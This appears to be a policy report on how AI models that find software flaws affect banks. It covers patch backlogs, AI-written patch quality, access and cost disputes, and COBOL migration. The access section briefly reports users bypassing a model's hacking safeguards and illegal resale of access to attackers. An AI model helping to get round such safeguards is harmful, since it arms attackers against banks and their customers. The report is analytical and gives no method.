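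That ratio is approximate. Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals, so it sent more reports than the net increase shows. Some reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Most of the candidates are waiting at an earlier stage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent, as real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic writes that it also lacked the capacity to report many real ones. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an outside check. That left roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody outside the company had examined.

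Maintainers are short of time too. In May, some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed longer to design patches. Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which lets projects bypass the company's queue by signing up to receive AI findings. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says that the service is for projects that can already keep up with serious flaws, and that the reports have had no human review. Maintainers therefore get reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

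An early result suggests that this could be a lot of work. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 findings that OSS Scanner sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess the other nine. This is only one project, but it shows that the 94 percent rate may not apply to unreviewed findings. The outside firms gave priority to the most serious candidates, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix.

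VulnCheck is right that the gap between finding and fixing flaws has widened, but its comparison of fixes to findings is too harsh. It calls the whole programme a staggering failure because Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, yet most of those findings never reached a maintainer. The ledger also seems to lag behind the real number of fixes, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes some 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first, whereas Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings.

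The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE records, according to VulnCheck. However, the details of most unpatched flaws are still secret, so this count is weak evidence of what attackers would do with them.

Companies that own their code can probably fix it faster than volunteers. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of its tools to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and said they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code. A bank that repairs its own COBOL is in the same position, though its changes may take longer to test. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners, but does not give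 the number fixed. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### How good AI-written patches are

If AI could also write reliable patches, repair might speed up along with discovery. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers had planted the flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. *DRISHTI* (Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran, 2026) reports that the systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws and patched 68 percent, at an average cost of $152 per task.

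The 86 percent combines the work of all seven teams. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes a score table in which the winning system alone found 61 percent. That table counts 70 flaws, while Ramachandran and colleagues count 63. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program fail. A patch had to remove the flaw and preserve the program's intended functions. The organisers tested each patch separately, assessed the patches by hand after the competition, and deducted points for wrong ones.

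Later studies found that automatic tests can make AI patches look much better than they are. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 patching tasks from real C and C++ projects. The top three agents passed on more than 97 percent of the tasks when the researchers only replayed the input that had caused the original crash. Their pass rates fell to between 75 and 82 percent when the researchers also tried related inputs, and to roughly half when the patched program also had to handle normal inputs correctly. To check normal inputs, the researchers compared the program's output with that of a carefully repaired version and ran the project's own tests.

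A patch can pass the test for a crash without fixing the flaw that caused it. In one example, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, sometimes failed to pack a long set of values into a list. A later part of the program treated the values as a list, read the wrong memory and crashed. The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped that crash but left similar ones possible elsewhere. The program could also continue with the wrong values without warning. In a core banking system, an error of that kind could put wrong balances in the ledger.

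PatchBench is harder than everyday patching because it uses flaws whose cause is far from where the program crashes. It also alters the code so that agents cannot reproduce a published fix from memory. The agents tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken on security tasks, so the exact pass rates will soon be out of date. Patches will still need to be tested against more than the original crash.

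*CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a manual audit of 51 AI patches that had passed the crash test. The audit found that 34 of them acceptably protected against the reported fault, and half of those had the same effect as the developers' own repair. The remaining 17 of the 51 broke something the program was supposed to do.

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their own patching agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex. Automatic tests showed no significant difference between the agents. Experts then compared their patches for 144 flaws without knowing which agent had written which. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged 37 pairs equal. A bank that relied only on automatic tests could not have told which agent was better.

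These studies all used C, C++ or Java, and most of the flaws cause a crash that a computer can detect. A missing approval check in a COBOL payment program causes no crash, so someone has to write a test for the correct behaviour before an AI agent can check its patch.

### The work left for the bank

AI can help with nearly every step of a repair, but some of the slowest parts depend on the bank's own staff and calendar.

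| Step | What AI can speed up | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the flaw | Reproducing it on a test system | Decide what the program should do |
| Writing the fix | Drafting code and finding copies of the same mistake | Have someone who knows the program review it |
| Testing | Writing tests and comparing results | Have business staff confirm that changed results are right |
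| Approval | Preparing the change record | Have a responsible manager accept the risk |
| Installation | Preparing scripts to install and reverse the change | Wait for a suitable window |

Testing may offer the largest gain. A bank could adapt the comparison in PatchBench by running a past day's transactions through both the old and the patched program and comparing every balance. AI could write the scripts and sort the differences, leaving business staff to judge only the ones that matter. But a replay covers only what happened that day, so replaying an ordinary day would miss a mistake in the year-end interest calculation.

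Suppose a bank with quarterly releases takes 10 days to confirm a flaw, 10 to write the fix and 20 to test it, and then waits 45 days on average for the next release. The repair takes 85 days. If AI cuts confirming and writing to one day each, the total falls to 67 days. Moving to monthly releases without AI would save more, cutting the average wait to 15 days and the total to 55. Doing both would cut the total to 37 days.

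These delays also create a backlog that Faghani's model leaves out. At 20 repairs a month and 85 days per repair, about 56 repairs are in progress at any time, even if the staff keep up. At 37 days per repair, the number falls to about 24.

Larger releases are also more likely to include a faulty fix. If 5 percent of fixes are still faulty after testing, a monthly release of 20 fixes has about a 64 percent chance of containing at least one faulty fix, and a quarterly release of 60 has about a 95 percent chance. A bank that uses AI to write more patches therefore needs better tests and a way to remove one bad fix without undoing the others.

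Much of a bank's repair work also begins with patches from its suppliers. Suppliers that use AI to find and fix more flaws release more patches. Anthropic reported in May that a release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. The bank doesn't write these patches, but it has to test each one with its own systems and find a time to install it.

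## Who gets the tools first

A backlog of unfixed flaws does less harm while attackers lack the tools to find them. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time before attackers had such tools. A few large American banks had access early, European banks had to wait, and small banks depend on what their core provider has done.

### Access since April 2026

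Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 organisations. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named launch partners, alongside companies such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. In late May, ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) reported that no European bank had access to Mythos and that talks between the EU and Anthropic had stalled, just as the ECB was calling in euro-area banks to discuss the risk. ActuIA concludes that the ECB was asking banks to use a tool they could not get. But in the passage it quotes, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, asks only that banks deal faster with long-standing security issues, which they could begin without Mythos. ActuIA is right that EU law gave the banks no claim to the tool, because Anthropic chose its own partners.

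On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The new organisations came from 15 countries, and Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Crisanto and colleagues name a few, including the payments network Swift, the New York Stock Exchange and ENISA. The new countries included France, Germany, Italy and Spain, but outsiders cannot tell how many of their banks Anthropic admitted.

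OpenAI checked identities instead of choosing partners. It released GPT-5.5 to the public a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme in which security staff who verify their identity get fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. It also gave a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI describes this version as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

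GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, so Anthropic's partners spent just a few weeks as the only outsiders with a model that good. They kept an advantage over ordinary customers, because OpenAI's default filters blocked most work on exploits.

Anthropic later adopted a similar arrangement. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

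In June, the US government interrupted this arrangement with an export-control order. Officials worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it look for flaws. Anthropic disabled both models for all foreign users, according to Crisanto and colleagues. American organisations seem to have lost access too, because the Commerce Secretary later let 100 vetted ones, including banks, use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the order within weeks, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass.

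The interruption was short, but a European bank that had just come to rely on Mythos for scanning would have had to stop scanning. A bank outside the United States would be wise to have a second model ready, ideally one that no foreign government can switch off, even if it is weaker.

By December 2026, anyone could buy a model with safeguards that was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, and vetted defenders could use versions with fewer restrictions. Large banks now have little trouble getting a capable model. They differ more in how long they have had one and how much of their own code they can scan with it.

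### How long the head start lasts

Defenders keep their head start after a model's public release as long as its safeguards hold. Some attackers get around the safeguards, or buy access from the illegal resellers that Britain's NCSC described in November. The head start ends for good once an open-weight model is equally capable, because nobody can enforce safeguards on it.

AISI estimated in July that open models lag by four to seven months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so by that estimate an open model of the same ability would arrive between 7 August and 7 November. If the estimate was right, the head start from Mythos Preview is already over.

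It may have been wrong. AISI was unsure that open models would keep pace, and Crisanto and colleagues were still relying on the July figure in September. The attacks the NCSC described in November used only known weaknesses, so either open models are behind schedule or attackers have not needed the models' full ability.

A simple subtraction shows what the lag means for one flaw in a core:

time to spare = lag of open models − delay in getting access − time to repair

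This example assumes that the invented bank with quarterly releases finds the flaw on its first day with the model, then needs 85 days to confirm, fix, test and install a repair. A negative result means that attackers have an equivalent model before the repair is in place.

| Start of access | Delay after 7 April | Time to spare, four-month lag | Time to spare, seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
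| 7 April, with the launch partners | 0 days | 37 days | 129 days |
| 2 June, with the wider group | 56 days | −19 days | 73 days |
| 16 July, when the core provider FIS announced its access | 100 days | −63 days | 29 days |

Only the launch partner is safe under both estimates. If the bank used AI and moved to monthly releases to cut its repair time to 37 days, the June group would have 29 days to spare even with the shorter lag, but an organisation that started in mid-July would still be 15 days late.

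These results are for a single flaw, and a thorough first scan may find hundreds. With a four-month lag, a launch partner has to begin a repair within the first 37 days to finish it in time. At 20 repairs a month, it could finish about 24 before the lag ended, or about 85 with a seven-month lag. If 500 flaws needed repair, as in the earlier example, that would be 5 to 17 percent of them. The head start was long enough for a bank to fix its worst flaws, if it could identify them, but far too short to clear the backlog.

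Banks are in a better position than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, an attacker with an open model still has to obtain a bank's private COBOL before searching it, so the deadline is tightest for open-source components and widely sold products. Second, defenders get a new head start each time a more capable closed model appears, because they can use it to look for flaws that open models will find some months later. A bank that always scans with the newest model can stay ahead on newly discoverable flaws if it repairs each one within that lag and does not fall behind on the rest.

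### Small banks and their core providers

Even with access to Mythos in April, a small bank that rents its core would often have had to rely on its provider to scan the code and write any patch. CSBS's *Adapting to the Digital Age* reports that over half of the community banks that responded to a survey by US state bank supervisors relied exclusively on their core provider, while almost a third worked with another vendor as well. Community Banking Connections' *Cybersecurity Threats and the Risk Posed to Community Banks* adds that community banks struggle to hire security staff because larger banks can pay more.

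FIS, one of the three largest US core providers, announced on 16 July that it had joined Project Glasswing and was using Mythos 5 to scan its own systems (FIS, 2026). It may have started earlier, in which case the last row of the table is too pessimistic. *Securing the future of financial infrastructure* reports that the work "has already surfaced findings", and FIS promises to fix them and to share insights with the industry. "Findings" could mean a few minor faults or hundreds of serious ones, so a client bank should ask FIS how many affect the core platform it uses and when the fixes will arrive.

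FIS runs payment systems as well as cores, so its scans may protect many institutions. But it has the smallest core business of the three, among both banks and credit unions. The Kansas City Fed puts its share of credit unions at 3 percent, compared with 31 percent for Fiserv and 12 percent for Jack Henry. It therefore matters more to small institutions whether Fiserv and Jack Henry have access to Mythos, but this is less clear. They may be among the partners that Anthropic has not named.

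FS-ISAC expects larger suppliers to adopt AI scanning quickly while others fall behind for lack of money or staff. Attackers may then target the slower suppliers to get into banks. It also says suppliers may pass the cost of the new tools on to their customers. Its advisory gives banks a list of questions to ask suppliers, with notes on what a good answer contains. According to the notes, a good supplier can deploy urgent fixes within days, and it tests AI-written fixes before installing them and can reverse a bad one. FS-ISAC keeps the notes separate from the questionnaire so that suppliers don't see the model answers.

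A fixed monthly or quarterly patching cycle is one warning sign. Many core systems would fail by that standard, including those that large banks run themselves. A fixed cycle is less worrying if the supplier also has a tested emergency route, so a bank should ask about both before judging.

The questions help a bank judge its provider but give it little power to change providers. The American Bankers Association's *ABA Survey* (2025) found that 35 percent of banks were dissatisfied with their core provider, but only one in five expected to switch. Providers therefore have limited reason to fear losing customers over slow patches. Community bankers in the CSBS survey were most satisfied with their provider's security, risk management and technical sophistication. Their satisfaction may be deserved, but a bank that cannot read the code has few ways to check.

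SouthState (2026), a bank that advises smaller banks, recommends that they demand faster notice of flaws and faster mitigation from critical suppliers. It also suggests deciding in advance which connections staff may cut without waiting for a change window. A small bank can do this without access to the code. SouthState's description of the threat is less reliable. It wrote in May that "any kid with Mythos can now bring down a bank", but at the time Anthropic was giving the model only to selected organisations, and AISI had tested it only on weakly defended networks.

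### The dispute over cost

By late 2026 the heads of several large banks were complaining about having to pay AI companies for protection against AI. At an event in November, JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The remark became public in December. *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, reports that Dimon spoke a few days after a serious failure of JPMorgan's consumer systems.

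Two other bank chiefs privately shared his resentment. One chief executive said his bank had moved to cheaper AI models for almost everything except cyber defence, which still needed the best ones. An executive at a large US bank expected updating its systems to cost more than the bank had promised to save with AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had taken steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", including delaying Mythos so that defenders could prepare. The delay did help defenders, and JPMorgan was one of the first to benefit. Crisanto and colleagues report accusations that Anthropic exaggerated the danger to attract attention to its products. They cite a count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI used it 30 times. The count is poor evidence of exaggeration, because a company that faced greater risks would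 also mention them more often.

Dimon's comparison is only partly fair. AI companies did not write the flaws in banks' software, many of which are older than the companies. But their models have made those flaws much easier to exploit, so banks must do in months the work they had expected to spread over years. The AI companies also earn money from this rush, though none of this settles who should pay.

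The largest figure in the dispute is a Boston Consulting Group estimate, cited by 董, that a rushed overhaul could cost the world's banks $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly one. It appears to cover replacing the banks' encryption, after the AI companies disclosed new weaknesses in some of the methods now in use, and has little to do with flaws in core banking code. There is no comparable estimate for finding and repairing those flaws.

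Large banks can at least negotiate with the AI companies. A small bank would pay for the tools through higher fees to its core provider, and would have no say in which model the provider buys or how often it scans.

### Gold Eagle and other shared remedies

Banks could avoid each paying for the same search by pooling the work. In August, Almazora (2026) reported in *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* that Dimon has been trying to bring American companies together around a common approach to AI risk. The main public scheme is Gold Eagle, the US clearing house for software flaws. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June, and the government launched it on 14 July.

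The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Reports come in through VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software removes duplicates, checks whether the flaws are real and ranks them, so specialists can pass the urgent ones to whoever must fix them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything.

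The results so far are hard to judge. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but it gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that the scheme's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on how researchers report flaws, thought it could be useful if it checked reports before they reached maintainers and sent the fixes to everyone affected. She doubted that the institute had enough analysts, and said a central store of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target". She also urged the government to record a baseline now, because without one nobody would know whether the scheme had helped.

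Other experts saw less need for it. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, said private companies were already doing the job well. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. Chainguard has its own coordination project, as do the Linux Foundation and IBM with Red Hat, so some of the critics are also competitors. Lorenc did see an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and how to respond.

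That role could help small banks most. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, similarly argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared information would help small infrastructure operators that lack the resources to identify and handle new flaws alone. A bank that cannot scan its core could still use a warning to restrict a connection while it waits for the provider's patch.

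In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 US law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A bank should therefore check what protection applies before it reports anything.

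A bank gains almost nothing by reporting flaws in its own COBOL. No other institution runs the program, so no one else needs the fix, and the report would put a description of the flaw in one more place where an attacker might find it. Gold Eagle is better suited to the open-source components and commercial products that many banks share. A flaw in a packaged core falls between these two cases. The provider has to write the fix, but hundreds of client banks may need to know what to do until it arrives.

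## Whether AI can replace the old code

Scans, shared warnings and barriers help a bank keep using its old core. If AI could safely rewrite that core in a modern language, slow patching would be a temporary problem. AI models already translate much COBOL quickly and correctly, but it is still hard to show that the new program handles every account as the old one did, and to move millions of customers onto it.

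### The steps of a migration

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) describes four approaches. A bank can rehost its COBOL by running it unchanged on cheaper machines, or refactor it by reorganising the code without changing what it does. It can also rewrite the programs in a language such as Java, or replace them with a commercial product. Only rewriting and replacing get rid of the COBOL, and AI changes the cost of rewriting more than the cost of the other approaches.

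A rewrite starts with recovering the rules the old code follows. AI probably helps most at this step. A model can read all the code, follow a payment from program to program, and notice that two programs depend on each other only because they share a file. But it can't tell which odd results are mistakes and which customers and other systems now rely on. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a study from American Express, calls the odd results that others rely on "broken-as-usual".

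The bank then translates the code and runs the old and new programs on the same inputs to see whether they behave alike. It copies the accounts into the new databases and checks the totals. For some weeks or months it runs both systems in parallel and compares the balances each day. It then switches over, and the new system becomes the bank's official record. After that, going back gets harder every hour because the newest transactions exist only in the new system.

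AI can write the conversion scripts and sort the differences between the old and new systems. But the year-end calculations still run only once a year, so a three-month parallel run may miss them.

### A cent of interest

A careless translation can change a bank's results. For example, a COBOL program calculates one day's interest on a balance of $1,560 at 3.65 percent a year, which is 0.01 percent a day. The exact answer is 15.6 cents. The program stores the result in dollars with two decimal places, and COBOL cuts off any further digits unless the programmer has written the word ROUNDED, so it records 15 cents. A Java version that rounds to the nearest cent records 16 cents.

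| Method | Interest for one day | Interest for 365 days, without compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $0.156 | $56.94 |
| COBOL, cutting off digits | $0.15 | $54.75 |
| Java, rounding | $0.16 | $58.40 |

Across a million accounts with varied balances, the new program would pay an average of about half a cent more per account per day, or some $1.8 million a year. Many real programs keep more decimal places, which makes the difference smaller. Rounding may be fairer to customers, but the bank should make that choice deliberately.

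A translation into Java can also cut off digits as COBOL does and still produce the wrong amount. Java's ordinary type for fractions stores them in binary, which can't represent 0.29 exactly. If a program multiplies that number by 100 and drops the decimals, it gets 28 instead of 29. Java's exact decimal type avoids this, but a test will catch the mistake only if it includes an affected amount, such as 29 cents.

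### How closely translations match the original

No general method can prove that any two programs always behave alike, so banks have to rely on tests. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, a 2025 IBM Research study by Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, shows how quickly small error rates compound. If a model translates each paragraph (a named block of COBOL code) correctly 90 percent of the time, it gets a whole ten-paragraph program right only about 35 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of getting a 1,033-paragraph program right, it would need to translate each paragraph correctly 99.99 percent of the time.

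Success rates on short programs are therefore weak evidence of how well AI would translate a core banking system. Dau and colleagues trained a specialised model that correctly translated 84 percent of a set of small COBOL exercises into Java at the first attempt. In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) translated 319 public COBOL programs into C and checked each with about 500 test inputs. Their method feeds simplified versions of failed tests back to the model, and it was at least 12 percent more accurate than earlier methods.

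Entin and colleagues name decimal arithmetic and starting values as sources of error. In one of their examples, a program compares two pieces of text and prints a message if they match. When the user enters nothing, the COBOL version still prints the message, because the compiler has given both the same starting value. A C version that doesn't set those starting values may behave differently.

Conventional translators, which follow fixed rules, make fewer such mistakes. The open-source compiler GnuCOBOL, which converts COBOL to C, passes 9,700 of 9,748 standard tests. But it turned one simple program into 283 lines of C, where a person would need about 20. Translation does little to help a bank patch faster if its programmers can't read the resulting code.

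How well AI translates old code seems to depend more on the code's complexity than on its language. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code moved 12 features of a business system from Visual Basic 6, an old Microsoft language, to C#, taking about five minutes per feature. The new code matched the old in 92 percent of checks on simple features but only 47 percent on complex ones. The agent had one attempt at each feature. Further rounds of repair might have raised the match rate, though *AgentModernize* (2026) found that feedback sometimes made translated code worse.

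The most useful test for banks comes from American Express. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) describes the migration of a 33,429-line COBOL program similar to those the company uses. A code generator produced the Java, while AI agents proposed test cases and repairs. The 849 final tests entered 96 percent of the program's paragraphs and covered 78 percent of the possible outcomes of its decisions. The researchers found and fixed 61 defects in the Java, and by the end the two versions matched on every test.

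To check how much that agreement proved, the researchers then planted 450 faults in the Java, one at a time, and reran the tests. The tests caught 214 of them, or 48 percent, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of fault.

| Planted fault | Faults in code the tests reached | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Missing write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| AND and OR swapped | 45 | 13 |
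| Table index off by one | 37 | 11 |
| Wrong rounding or precision | 35 | 0 |

The tests would have missed the interest error in the example above. Some of the other faults they missed could be security flaws. For example, if a payment needs approval from both a manager and a second clerk, replacing AND with OR lets either of them release it alone.

Better test inputs could catch some of the faults that the tests missed. Of the 32 missed faults that the researchers examined, 26 would have shown up with different input values. But the tests also left out runs that end in an error, and the researchers used GnuCOBOL instead of IBM's mainframe compiler. They do not claim that the Java program is ready to replace the original.

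### Anthropic's claim and IBM's answer

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that teams using AI could modernise their COBOL code "in quarters instead of years". It named no bank that had done so and gave no measurements. IBM's shares then fell 13.2 percent, their biggest drop in more than 25 years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*.

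IBM replied the same day in *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), which argued that translating code addresses almost none of the difficulty, because a core also depends on the mainframe's databases, transaction manager, security and recovery systems. An IBM spokesman called translating COBOL "the easy part" in VentureBeat's *IBM's $40B stock wipeout is built on a misconception*.

Each company was defending something it sells, and they were partly describing different jobs. Anthropic's plan is to move one component at a time, running old and new code side by side, with the bank's engineers deciding which tests are enough. IBM was mainly writing about leaving the mainframe. IBM is right that translation is only part of that work, but the American Express results suggest that even translation isn't easy if the bank has to be sure the new code is correct.

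IBM told VentureBeat that Royal Bank of Canada and the Australian bank ANZ had both modernised without moving off the mainframe, so neither project was a replacement. Thomas reports that Royal Bank of Canada used IBM's AI assistant to map the dependencies in its core applications. A 2025 IBM brochure quotes ANZ as saying that within eight months it had set up an automated process for building and releasing about 40 applications, including three critical core banking systems. Both accounts are vendor success stories, and neither gives figures for failed changes or patching times.

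The most discouraging figures come from IBM's *Planning a move off your mainframe?*, which claims that 86 percent of organisations have started to modernise but only 22 percent report success. It gives no source and doesn't define success. If both figures are shares of all organisations, about a quarter of those that started report success, though this counts projects still under way as failures.

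The same document draws on 43 studies, 40 percent of them in banking, that IBM made for clients considering or attempting a move. After IBM's review, 42 of the clients halted their plans. The other went ahead and took three years, although its new supplier had estimated one year. IBM keeps the business of clients that stay, so this is weak evidence that the moves would have failed. But the overlooked costs the document lists, such as converting old tapes and running two systems at once, are real, and a language model does not remove them.

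### TSB's migration in 2018

A bank can move every balance correctly and still fail its customers, as the British bank TSB did. TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015 and planned to move TSB to a British version of Sabadell's own platform, which its IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run.

TSB first planned to go live in November 2017. The PRA says TSB later admitted that this date had been "based on very little information". TSB then chose April 2018. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to investigate, criticised the board for not asking why a delay of about four months was enough when some of the work was seven months behind. BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* reports that the new system had more than 2,000 known defects when it went live, but the board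 had heard of only 800.

TSB moved five million customers and their 1.3 billion records over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, according to Which?'s *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis* (2018). TSB (2019) reported that every account arrived correct "to the penny". The services customers use to reach those accounts then failed. Two new data centres were supposed to share the traffic, but parts that should have been identical had different settings. The code also had faults, and capacity was too low.

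TSB had planned to test both data centres working together, but in the last weeks it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The PRA found that staff made this decision informally, did not document it and did not refer it to senior managers. TSB's board rejects some of the criticism, pointing to nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from its suppliers.

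Up to 1.9 million TSB customers could not bank online, some of them for weeks, and all 550 branches had problems. Computer Weekly reports that some customers could see other people's accounts and that fraud attacks reached 70 times their normal level. The move off Lloyds' platform was irreversible, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

The failure cost TSB £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses. In 2022 the FCA fined it £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, both after a discount for settling, according to the Bank of England. A few months later the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620.

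Better code translation would not have prevented most of this. An AI tool might have spotted the different settings in the two data centres if someone had asked it to compare them, but that would have helped only if the managers had been willing to delay the launch.

### Whether a new core would be safer

The security case for replacing an old core is that a bank could patch a modern one in days. More programmers can read the modern code, and they can change one part without changing the others and run automated tests after each change. Supervisors such as the ECB also want banks to replace legacy technology where they can.

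Replacing the old code also creates security risks. IBM notes that new code tends to be less stable than code that has run for 10 or 15 years, and that other platforms may lack an equivalent of the mainframe's detailed access checks. A Java system usually depends on many open-source components, and attackers can study their patches to find the flaws they fix. New cores also tend to have more connections to other systems. Even a perfect translation copies the old program's flaws. If the COBOL version never checked for a second approval, the Java version won't either, and it will still pass an equivalence test.

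Whether the bank ends up safer depends on how many flaws appear and how quickly it fixes them. If an exploit is ready in nine hours, the bank with quarterly releases and 20 days of testing leaves each known flaw open to attack for 64.6 days. Four such flaws a year in its old core would add up to about 260 days of exposure. A new core with 40 flaws a year would have about 105 days if the bank patched each one within three days, but 385 if it took ten. These flaw counts are invented, and the sum treats all flaws as equally dangerous. Still, a new core can be worse than the old one if the bank doesn't patch it quickly enough.

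The bank is also exposed for longer during the move. IBM reports that 41 of its 43 clients expected to freeze their code or pay for two systems for at least three years, and the larger ones for five to ten. During that time, staff may have to make each security fix twice. AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, and the move would take longer than that even if AI cut it to one year.

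Tests written for a migration can also check security fixes to the old COBOL, so a bank can get some of the benefits without switching over. The 849 American Express tests took about 12 minutes to run on both versions. Building such tests is a sensible first step for most banks with an old core, because it speeds up patching now and makes a later migration safer.

### Changing the encryption

In December 2026 banks learned that their old systems need a change that can't wait for a rewrite. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that each had discovered weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so patching one product won't remove them. Organisations have to switch to different cryptographic methods.

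OpenAI and Anthropic say that the findings of their nonpublic cryptography research are not an immediate threat to the public. They say the findings also do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse is coming.

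The statement does not name the affected methods, explain how the models found the weaknesses, or give exact dates. A bank therefore can't tell from it whether an attacker might read its messages, forge their digital signatures, or both. The bank also can't estimate how much time or computing power an attack would need.

The official advice is to move quickly anyway. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency advised an immediate transition. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published the same day, eight technology companies supported US guidance that organisations should adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible. The eight include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not IBM or any bank. In Thomas's February article, IBM had already listed quantum-safe encryption among the mainframe's features, so banks with recent machines may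 have much of the technology they need.

Even with the technology available, a bank has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including links to other banks, stored records and old programs that check signatures. Some COBOL programs reserve a fixed space for each item in a record. An ordinary signature made with RSA, a widely used method, takes 256 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA, one of the new standards, takes at least 2,420. The new signature won't fit in a space sized for the old one, so programmers have to change the record and every program that reads it. When two banks exchange messages, both have to be ready to use the new methods.

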